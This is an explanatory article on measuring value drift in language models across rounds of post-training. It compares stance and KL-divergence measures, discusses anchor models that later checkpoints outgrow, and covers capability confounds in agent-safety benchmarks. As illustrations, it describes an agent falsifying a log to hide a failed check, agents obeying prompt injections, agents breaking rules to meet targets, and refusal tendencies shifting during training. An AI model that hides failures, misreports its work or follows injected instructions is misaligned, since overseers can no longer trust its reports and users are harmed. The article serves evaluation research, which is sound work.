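# When later checkpoints outgrow the original model used to measure value drift

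## How an original model is used to measure value drift

A developer makes a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that people or another model rated higher. Many developers use iterative post-training, which means they repeat post-training several times, often with data that the model wrote in the previous round. Each saved version of the model is a checkpoint, and $\pi_t$ is the checkpoint after round $t$.

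Published training recipes differ in what carries over from one round to the next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each using new preference ratings and synthetic data sampled from the latest models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers), a second SFT stage on a selection of its own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers keep updating its training answers from internal chats and user traffic. The developers of Qwen-CUA, a model that operates computers, restart every SFT run from the same early checkpoint, so that improvements carry over through the data rather than through what *Qwen-CUA* (2026) calls "inherited optimization drift". This keeps unwanted change from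 building up through the weights, but it can still build up through the data.

Any of these rounds can change more than the skill it targets. Value drift is a change across checkpoints in what a model favours, refuses or recommends when it understands the choice before it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that asking a model about its own values is a poor way to detect drift, because the parameters that may have shifted also produce the self-description. Evaluators instead keep the original model unchanged as the anchor model, $\pi_0$, give the same inputs to it and to a later checkpoint, and treat the difference as drift. This method assumes that the anchor can still handle those inputs, which may stop being true as later checkpoints improve.

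The two main ways to compare a later checkpoint with the original model are to read the positions expressed in their answers and to compare the probabilities they assign to the same text.

### Drift in the stances a model takes

The clearest definition of the first kind comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They begin with prompts that call for a judgement and not just a fact, such as whether a country should stop immigration. A second model reads each answer and gives the probability that it supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Averaged over all prompts and answers on topic $T$, those probabilities make up the model's value on that topic, $v(T)$, a list of three numbers. The drift magnitude for a stance $s$ is then a subtraction:

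$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

If support for immigration has an average probability of 0.30 at one checkpoint and 0.45 at a later one (invented figures), the drift magnitude for support is +0.15. The formula can compare any two checkpoints, and setting $t = 0$ gives drift from the anchor.

Bhatia and colleagues built their prompt set, V-PRISM, from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They turned statements into questions, filtered out the purely factual ones, sorted the rest into 11 topics and kept 50 per topic, 550 in all. Every checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of those classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

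Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted values substantially and quickly. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, changed the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 but raised that of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, although neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

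Preference optimisation came next, with two popular preference datasets and three algorithms. PPO trains the model against a learned reward, DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and SimPO is a simpler version of DPO that needs no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but it would be safer to say that the drift is generally smaller than in SFT. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 shift that Alpaca produced on immigration. On abortion, no algorithm moved any stance by more than 0.13.

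They also asked whether the algorithms or the data explained the small shifts. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same position and differ in style, so a model can learn little about values from them. The researchers therefore generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. With these pairs, rewarding support raised the small Llama's supportive stance on immigration by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but did not change it under PPO.

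Preference optimisation (DPO) played a larger part in a study of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, released every training stage. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the 7-billion-parameter version and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. The fuller write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes a test of 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor". A judge model rates how strongly each answer opposes or favours each of the two values, and a statistical model of the kind used to rank chess players turns these ratings into a ranking of the values. The ranking changed most during DPO and the SFT stage that taught the model to follow instructions. It changed least during the final stage, reinforcement learning, perhaps because that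 stage rewarded only answers that a program could verify.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a safety regression in the same open training pipeline to individual preference examples. If Olmo's preference data consistently favoured compliance, it had the contrast between better and worse answers that Bhatia and colleagues found missing from the standard datasets. Based on their synthetic experiment, we would then expect a visible shift. The studies' measures also differ, since a ranking shows only which values gained relative to others.

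Sun and colleagues caution that most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse. Many values in the test are associated with refusal, so this single shift moved a whole group of them. They could predict the value changes from the preference data before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.741, but they suspect that the prediction mostly picked up this one tendency.

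Both studies also start from a pretrained model that is barely an assistant. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" to each question before their base models would answer it properly. The Olmo write-up calls its base model "unsafe" because it only predicts the next piece of text, and so goes along with harmful requests. Measuring such a model probably doesn't capture a preference at all. For iterative post-training, the first checkpoint that answers as an assistant seems a more useful reference point.

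Neither study follows a model through many rounds of training on its own output. One researcher did so in a small five-week project with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model was first given an artificial trait, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to describe its own coding habits as insecure. In every round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge model kept two, and the model trained on those. Separate prompts then measured the trait again. After a round, the trait landed close to the average of the answers the judge had kept. Two measurements from the first round, how much the six answers varied and how closely the judge's choices tracked the trait, predicted the final value with a mean error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.431, so the traits moved a long way, mostly in the early rounds. In one set of runs that differed only in their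 random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. The project used only two small models, artificial traits and short loops, but it directly shows values moving under repeated self-training and suggests that the judge matters as much as the model.

Whether a shift is visible can depend on how the evaluator tests for it. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful examples, then tested them for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. In an early run, an overall score across seven dimensions did not move because only a few of them changed. With its reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave answers that looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until the training data was 90% harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator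 who tests the original model in one mode and a later checkpoint in the other would get a score that combines drift with the effect of switching modes.

### Drift in the probabilities a model gives to text

The second way of measuring drift needs no questions about immigration and no judge. A language model gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, so evaluators can compare two models by those probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

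$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the later checkpoint $\pi_t$ from the original model is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as $\pi_t$ produces answers to which the original model assigns low probability. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so an evaluator samples answers from $\pi_t$, divides each answer's probability under $\pi_t$ by its probability under the original model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

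Take an invented case with only two possible answers to a harmful request, refusing and complying. The anchor refuses 95% of the time and a later checkpoint 75%. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = 0.75\,\log\frac{0.75}{0.95} + 0.25\,\log\frac{0.25}{0.05} \approx 0.225 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping the two models gives about 0.144 instead, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The order above averages over what the later checkpoint writes, so new behaviour that the anchor would rarely produce weighs heavily. The swapped order averages over what the anchor writes, which gives heavy weight to behaviour that training has removed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses the same asymmetry to distinguish training methods, treating SFT as minimising the divergence from an ideal model in one direction and reinforcement learning as minimising it in the other.

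Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this identity in its proofs. Longer answers tend to have larger totals, so a KL figure means little unless it is labeled as per token or per answer.

A theorem in *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, connects the two ways of measuring drift. Let $f$ be any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the answer, such as the probability that a judge reads it as supportive. The average of $f$ can differ between checkpoint and anchor by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ over prompts, so a small divergence rules out a large change in stance. In the refusal example the bound is 0.67 but the true change is 0.20, and for long answers the bound becomes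 nearly useless. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.20, the divergence must stay under 0.02 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0001 nats per token for a 200-token answer.

The theorem does not work in reverse. A checkpoint that has learned to write longer answers or format them as lists can have a large KL divergence from the anchor and still hold the same opinions. In experiments, researchers have mostly linked KL divergence to ability. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence from the base model, measured on a new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks. A small KL divergence is therefore better evidence that a model's values have stayed the same than a large one is that they have changed.

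KL divergence is also used in training. PPO penalizes a model in proportion to its divergence from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Bhatia and colleagues think this penalty is probably why PPO barely changed values even on their synthetic pairs, and weakening it did allow larger shifts. Some training recipes replace this reference model during training, but that does not change the reference used to measure drift.

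### Why the reference stays fixed

A developer could also compare each checkpoint with the one just before it. The two would be close in ability, and the comparison would show what the latest round of training had changed. But it could miss slow change in one direction, because the difference between any two consecutive checkpoints might be small.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at the start, and each round of training lowers that rate by 2 percentage points. The developer has an alarm that sounds when refusals fall by 3 points or more. If the alarm compares each round with the previous one, the fall is always 2 points, so it never sounds, even though the model refuses only 75% of harmful requests after ten rounds. An alarm that compares each round with the original model sounds in round two, when the total fall reaches 4 points.

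A more sensitive alarm helps little because of noise. If the developer puts 500 requests to each checkpoint and every answer is an independent draw, the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An alarm set at 1 point would therefore sound in about one round out of four even if nothing had changed. Kaplan's method starts with a null test, which compares two samples of the unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is due to chance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) turns the alarm into a formal test, in which the evaluator sets a tolerance for acceptable change and the test limits the rate of false alarms. In trials on toxicity and translation, it needed hundreds of prompts. Such a tolerance still lets slow drift through if the reference moves forward every round.

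Slow drift is even harder to see in the KL divergences between neighbouring rounds. In the refusal example, these ten divergences add up to about 0.019 nats, while the divergence between the last checkpoint and the original is 0.225 nats, nearly twelve times as much.

With stance measures, by contrast, the changes measured over ten rounds add up exactly to the drift from the original model, provided the prompts, the judge and the recorded scores stay the same. A developer with one permanent test set could therefore store the original model's scores and never run it again. The evaluator needs the model itself to measure KL divergence, or to score new prompts when the test set grows to cover new uses. By then the model may no longer be available, as happened in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Stroganov let six commercial models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing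 instructions a model reads before a conversation, and later compared the values stated in the final prompts with those each model expressed without one. Gemini-3 Pro was left out of that comparison because its provider no longer offered it.

Drift does accumulate gradually in real training loops, though the clearest measurements are of text quality rather than values. *Break Step* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly trained models on their own text. After three generations, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by between a third and about double in five of the eight checkpoints studied. The paper attributes this to small errors adding up. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) applies the fixed-reference design to confidence, comparing every later generation with the same calibrated starting model.

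*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for monitoring models that improve themselves, argues most explicitly for a fixed reference. The framework measures drift from the initial model rather than the preceding one, so that noisy changes from cycle to cycle cannot mask the cumulative drift. The experiments ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 each from standard tests of programming, truthfulness and school mathematics, for up to 20 cycles per task.

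Their Goal Drift Index combines four comparisons with the initial output:

- semantic drift, the distance in meaning between the initial and the current answer, computed from numerical representations of the text (weight 0.38)
- distributional drift, the distance between the spread of earlier and of recent answers in that same representation (0.29)
- structural drift, the relative change in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks (0.21)
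- lexical drift, the difference in word frequencies (0.12)

The weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 come from a calibration phase in which people labelled examples of drift. Average drift stayed below the threshold in every domain, at 0.320 for code, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness.

It is hard to conclude much about values from this, because none of the four components refers to a preference or a refusal, and replacing a wrong solution with a correct one can raise all of them. The reporting is also inconsistent. Sahoo and colleagues write in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged, but give the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. A figure caption has 72.5% of tasks failing to converge, while the results table has a convergence rate of 91.0%. Sahoo and colleagues also count 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 20 for every task, although their rules stop a task once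 it converges. The calibration set has six tasks in one passage and 18 in another.

SAHOO's cycles revise the prompt but not the weights, so the "improved" model is the initial model with better instructions. Average quality rose only from 0.68 to 0.77. Because the reference and the model under test had the same underlying abilities throughout, the experiment hardly tests what happens when later checkpoints become more capable than the reference.

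## When an original model counts as too weak

An original model gradually becomes outdated as a reference. After several rounds of training, the latest checkpoint might repair a faulty database that the original cannot interpret, while both still give clear opinions on immigration. A useful definition of obsolescence therefore applies to individual inputs, not the whole model.

### Competence on a single input

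The anchor model is too weak to serve as a reference on an input when it cannot understand the choice or cannot carry out the options. A model that misunderstands a question can still write a fluent answer, perhaps prompted by a stray word, but that answer reveals no preference about the choice. A model that can carry out only one option has nothing to choose. For example, if a model lacks the skill to falsify a log file, leaving the log alone is poor evidence of honesty.

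Let $C_i(x)$ be 1 if model $\pi_i$ understands the choice in input $x$ and can carry out every option when told to, and 0 otherwise. The shared-competence set for checkpoint $t$ contains the inputs that both models can handle:

$$S_t = \{x : C_0(x) = 1 \text{ and } C_t(x) = 1\}$$

The competence share is the fraction of the inputs of interest that the anchor understands and can act on. Some inputs may matter more than others, so each gets a weight $w(x)$, and the weights add up to 1:

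$$c_0 = \sum_x w(x)\,C_0(x)$$

It makes sense to judge the original model only on inputs that the later checkpoint can handle. If neither model can do a task, the later checkpoint has no preference to compare, so a stronger original model wouldn't help the evaluator.

The competence share can depend as much on how tasks are weighted as on the anchor. In an invented example, an anchor is competent on 95% of requests for advice, 60% of short programming tasks and 5% of tasks that would take a person a full day. If users' requests are 70% advice, 20% short programming and 10% long tasks, the competence share is 0.79. A year later the mix is 30%, 30% and 40%, and the share has dropped to 0.485 although the anchor is the same. An evaluator who cares only about the long tasks would have put the share at 0.05 from the start.

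The abilities of real systems are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is competent at one kind of work is also competent at a closely related kind.

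Competence on a single task is also a matter of degree. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its test tasks six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page METR updates regularly, describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were the anchor, its competence share on those tasks would be about one third under a strict rule that requires it to succeed every time, and two thirds under a lenient rule that requires it to succeed at least once. An evaluator should choose the rule before looking at any drift scores, since a lenient rule includes more inputs on which the anchor's behaviour is partly luck.

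### Weak anchors and bad anchors

An original model can have the wrong values from the start. Suppose it helped people write threatening letters, and later checkpoints refuse. The original model understood those requests and could have refused them, so the comparison measures drift correctly. The drift in this case is an improvement, and a score of zero would have meant that later checkpoints still helped write the letters.

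People can also stop endorsing values they once approved. A developer might have wanted its first model to refuse every question about drug doses but now prefer careful answers. Here too the measured change is real, but the developer now approves of it.

Replacing either anchor with a more capable model would not settle the dispute over which values are right. An obsolete anchor, by contrast, may have good values, but its outputs no longer show what it favours on inputs that are too difficult for it. One way to tell these cases apart is to have the anchor explain the options and their consequences. If it explains them correctly and keeps choosing an option that people dislike, they disagree with its values. If it can't explain them, it is too weak for that input.

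### Four test cases

The easiest case is a moral dilemma in plain language. Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient is unharmed, and the colleague asks the nurse to keep quiet. An anchor with enough post-training to respond as an assistant can give a usable answer, because it only has to recommend something. But even with plain wording, the anchor and a later checkpoint may not understand the dilemma equally well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that recent models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a later checkpoint notices a consideration that the anchor missed, its recommendation may change because it is more capable, even if its values are the same.

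The hardest case is a twelve-hour software task in which an agent has to move a company's database to a new system and show that no records were lost. In hour eleven a check fails, and the agent could hide the failure by editing the log, which it has permission to do. An anchor that gets stuck in hour two never faces this temptation, so it has no usable answer on the task as set. A careless evaluator could still count its accurate log as honesty.

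The evaluator could instead give the anchor the later checkpoint's first eleven hours of work and let it take over. Many models that couldn't do that work would still recognise that writing "passed" beside a failed check is a lie, so the anchor may have a usable answer to this smaller question. But it is a different question, because the anchor hasn't spent eleven hours on a goal that it can now reach only by cheating. The record of those hours may also be too long or technical for the anchor to follow.

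The anchor is most clearly too weak when it cannot process an image or use a tool that the test involves. In late 2023, Anthropic's Claude could neither look at a photo nor search the internet, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If that model were the anchor and were given a photograph of an injured child and asked whether to call the police, it would have no usable answer. It might have one if given a written description instead, but then whoever wrote the description would decide which details count.

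Competence with tools is harder to judge because it depends partly on the software around the model. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left some out because they were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model call tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. An evaluator who adapts the software for an old anchor may get a usable answer from it, but should then run the later checkpoint with the same software. Otherwise, part of the difference between them will come from the setup.

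The fourth input is a question about events after the anchor's training data ends, such as whether a government was right to abandon a ceasefire signed last month. The anchor can't give a usable answer, though it may well guess, because its training data doesn't cover the terms or who broke them. A page of background can often fix this, since the anchor lacks information, not skill. Both models should get the same page. In iterative post-training, the later checkpoint may come from the same pretrained model and have no more information about the ceasefire than the anchor does.

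### How quickly the gap can open

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast models gain ability on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from that time.

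METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. The two models first appeared on the chart thirteen months apart, and the horizon grew at least sixteenfold, or four doublings, in that time. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

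To see what this means for the database task, we can write the curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (d/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $d$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Taken together with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, that makes $\beta$ equal to 1. On a twelve-hour task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 57% of the time, and a model with a one-hour horizon and the same steepness about 8% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, since 16 hours is a minimum and the steepness may differ between models. A model can also reach the failed check and still not finish the task. But if the anchor resembled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an evaluator would probably see it reach the eleventh hour in only a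 small minority of runs.

Time-horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, and in March 2026 it corrected an error in the statistical method after publishing its January estimates. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

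The rate of growth seems more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for judging an anchor, because the ratio between two models' horizons matters more than either value. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time as well.

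A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies outside METR's tests. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there, but horizons that differed widely in length, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

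Data from inside AI companies suggest a smaller gap on everyday work. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Still, OpenAI's own figures show that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Judging by those rates, a March agent kept as an anchor would succeed on about half as many of the shorter tasks as the October agent, and on a little over a third as many of the longer ones.

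METR's tests also leave out much of what a study of values needs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". A horizon therefore shows roughly which tasks the anchor can finish, but very little about which value choices it understands.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, partly fills this gap. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially while judgement lags behind. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, an anchor should remain usable for longer on questions of judgement than the coding horizons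 suggest.

These figures compare model generations, which can differ in size, pretraining data and tools as well as in post-training. Iterative post-training usually starts from a single pretrained model, so the gap between the original and later checkpoints may grow more slowly. We don't have comparable horizons for successive rounds of self-training.

### The argument against a weak anchor

The case for distrusting comparisons with an outgrown anchor has three premises:

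1. Value drift is a difference in what two models prefer on the same inputs.
2. A model's outputs reveal a preference about an input only if the model is competent on it, so a comparison needs both models to be competent.
3. The inputs that matter increasingly lie beyond the anchor's competence.

Comparing a checkpoint with the anchor therefore does not measure drift on a growing share of the inputs that matter. The definition of drift and the need for competence are enough to show that the comparison fails outside the shared-competence set. The claim about which inputs matter shows that this failure is serious, because a developer could otherwise ignore inputs outside that set.

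If values are general principles, two models can be compared on them without being given the same inputs. This works well for plain principles, but less well when somebody has to decide what a principle requires in an unfamiliar situation. For example, the anchor has never reached the late stages of a database migration, but it can answer whether an engineer may ever alter a log to hide a failure. If it answers no and the later checkpoint does so, the model's values seem to have drifted. If the later checkpoint instead deletes a misleading duplicate entry from the log, whether that breaks the anchor's principle depends on how the evaluator reads the principle, and the anchor may be unable to help.

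The comparison also pits the original model's stated principles against the later checkpoint's conduct. The original model might have altered the log too if it had been able to get that far, in which case there has been no drift. An evaluator can make the comparison fair by asking the later checkpoint the same general question, but that measures drift in stated principles, which could stay the same while the model's conduct changes.

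The need for competence can also be challenged, because a model may lean towards an option that it could not carry out. The evaluator can describe the two options in the database task, reporting the failed check or editing the log, and measure the probability that the anchor gives to each. An anchor that gives reporting 90% and editing 10% (invented figures) seems to have a preference, though it could never have done the migration. Probabilities can also reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score hides. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a similar point about ability, explaining that a hard test cannot separate a bad model from an extremely bad one because both score 0%.

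This objection is strong when the anchor understands the options and lacks only the skill to carry them out. In that case, requiring both kinds of competence seems too strict for questions about what a model would recommend. The objection is much weaker when the anchor doesn't understand the options, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, even text it doesn't understand. The anchor might give "report the failed check" a higher probability only because that phrase is more common in its training data. A sensible version of the premise would therefore treat option probabilities as informative only where a separate test shows that the anchor understands the options.

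The claim that important inputs are becoming too hard for the anchor is the easiest to doubt, because many value questions need little skill to answer. Bhatia and colleagues measured drift on immigration and abortion with short questions that 3-billion-parameter models could answer. A request for help with a threatening letter is no harder to understand now than it was for the first chat models. For a product that mostly gives advice, the share of inputs the anchor can handle competently could stay high for years.

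But the mix of uses is changing, at least at AI companies. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of its agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% from September. Such agents do much of their work out of sight, on inputs that an old anchor is least likely to handle competently. How much this weakness matters depends on whether a model's answers to simple questions predict its conduct in long tasks. If a model that condemns falsifying logs in conversation also avoids doing it eleven hours into a task, evaluators can learn most of what they need from inputs the anchor understands. METR's and OpenAI's figures can't show whether this is so, because they record whether a model finished the work, not what it chose to do along the way.

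## How greater capability can look like a change in values

As the database task showed, an anchor can look more honest than a later checkpoint only because it never gets far enough to cheat. A comparison has a capability confound when an evaluator mistakes such a difference in ability for a difference in values.

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised the general worry in *Safetywashing* (2024), which questions whether AI safety benchmarks really measure progress in safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability. A more capable model can then be mistaken for a safer one. In measurements of value drift, greater capability can also cause the opposite error, making a model with better values look worse.

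### From opportunity to observed harm

Before an evaluator can record a harm that a model chose, the model has to notice the harmful option, choose it and carry it out. The rate of observed harm is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{chooses} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{chosen})$$

Noticing and succeeding depend mainly on ability. The probability of choosing the harmful option after noticing it, which we can call willingness, is the closest of the three to what value drift means. These invented numbers show how far willingness and observed harm can diverge:

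| | Notices | Chooses, having noticed | Succeeds, having chosen | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| Later checkpoint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16.2% |

Observed harm rises more than fivefold even though willingness falls by 60%. The later checkpoint detects 4.5 times as many opportunities for harm and succeeds three times as often when it tries, which outweighs its lower willingness (4.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 5.4).

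The reverse can happen when training damages a skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an anchor notices 80% of opportunities to cause harm, takes 20% of those and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, giving an observed harm rate of 12.8%. A later checkpoint that has become worse at using tools notices 50%, takes 50% of those and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, giving a rate of 7.5%. Observed harm has fallen by about 40%, even though willingness to take a noticed opportunity has risen from 20% to 50%.

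An evaluator can learn little about willingness from observed harm alone. Since no probability exceeds 1, willingness must be at least as high as the rate of observed harm, but it could be anything above that. In the table, the anchor's willingness could be anywhere from 3% to 100% and the later checkpoint's from 16.2% to 100%, so the evaluator can't tell which is higher.

If the evaluator also knows how often each model notices and succeeds, dividing the observed harm rate by those two rates gives the model's willingness. But this works badly for a weak model, because dividing by a very small number magnifies the sampling error. With 500 tasks per model and the other two rates known exactly, the standard error of the estimated willingness would be about 0.02 for the later checkpoint and 0.13 for the anchor. Any error in the anchor's noticing or success rate would make its estimate even less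 certain.

Measured willingness can also differ between two models that would make the same decision about any opportunity they both noticed. Suppose half of all opportunities are blatant and half are subtle, and each model would take 10% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones if it noticed them. The weaker model notices only the blatant opportunities, so its measured willingness is 10%. The stronger model notices all of them, so its measured willingness is 25%. An evaluator can remove this difference by comparing the models only on opportunities that both notice.

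### Failed attempts and honest mistakes

Some safety benchmarks give a model credit for failing at a harmful task. AgentHarm gives a model tools and a harmful task with several steps, then measures how much of the task it completes. Wang and colleagues used a safety score of one minus that amount, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just as a refusal does. They ran this test and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Of the 18 models that completed the three most widely run tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1.

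This small model is unlikely to have had the best values in the group. It correctly answered only 30.4% of the questions on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, it recognised just 4% of the harmless records as harmless. But low capability doesn't guarantee a good AgentHarm score. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on GPQA, at 28.0%, and scored only 0.35 for safety.

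Formatting errors can have a similar effect. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in tool results. Some models gave valid output on as few as 38.7% of the items. If an evaluator counts invalid output as resistance, a model that can't write a proper tool call will look hard to attack. Wang and colleagues left invalid output out of the main score, then checked the extremes by recalculating it twice, once with all invalid output counted as safe and once with all of it counted as successful attacks.

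A low rate of misconduct can also hide a lot of poor work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 office-style scenarios in which breaking a rule would help the agent hit a performance target. Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive. Four judge models rated each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

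Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate, at 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity. Both figures can be true only if its runs without a violation had an average severity of at least 1. GPT-5.5's equivalent runs averaged no more than 0.1. A score of 1 means that the agent considered an unethical action and rejected it, while 2 covers negligence, mistakes and getting stuck while deliberating. Llama may therefore have avoided some violations because it made mistakes or got stuck, rather than because it showed restraint.

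Mistakes can count against a weak model too, when a judge reads them as bad intentions. In one scenario, an agent must order tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain, nausea and fever, and its plan gets a green cost rating only if the tests cost $500 or less. Qwen3.6-27B chose $450 of laboratory tests and described a CT scan as "not necessary initially". The larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview identified a possible surgical emergency, ordered the scan and accepted a red rating. The smaller model's plan counted as a violation, but a model with less medical knowledge could have written it in good faith. The smaller model's reasoning also mentioned the budget, so cost probably influenced the plan too.

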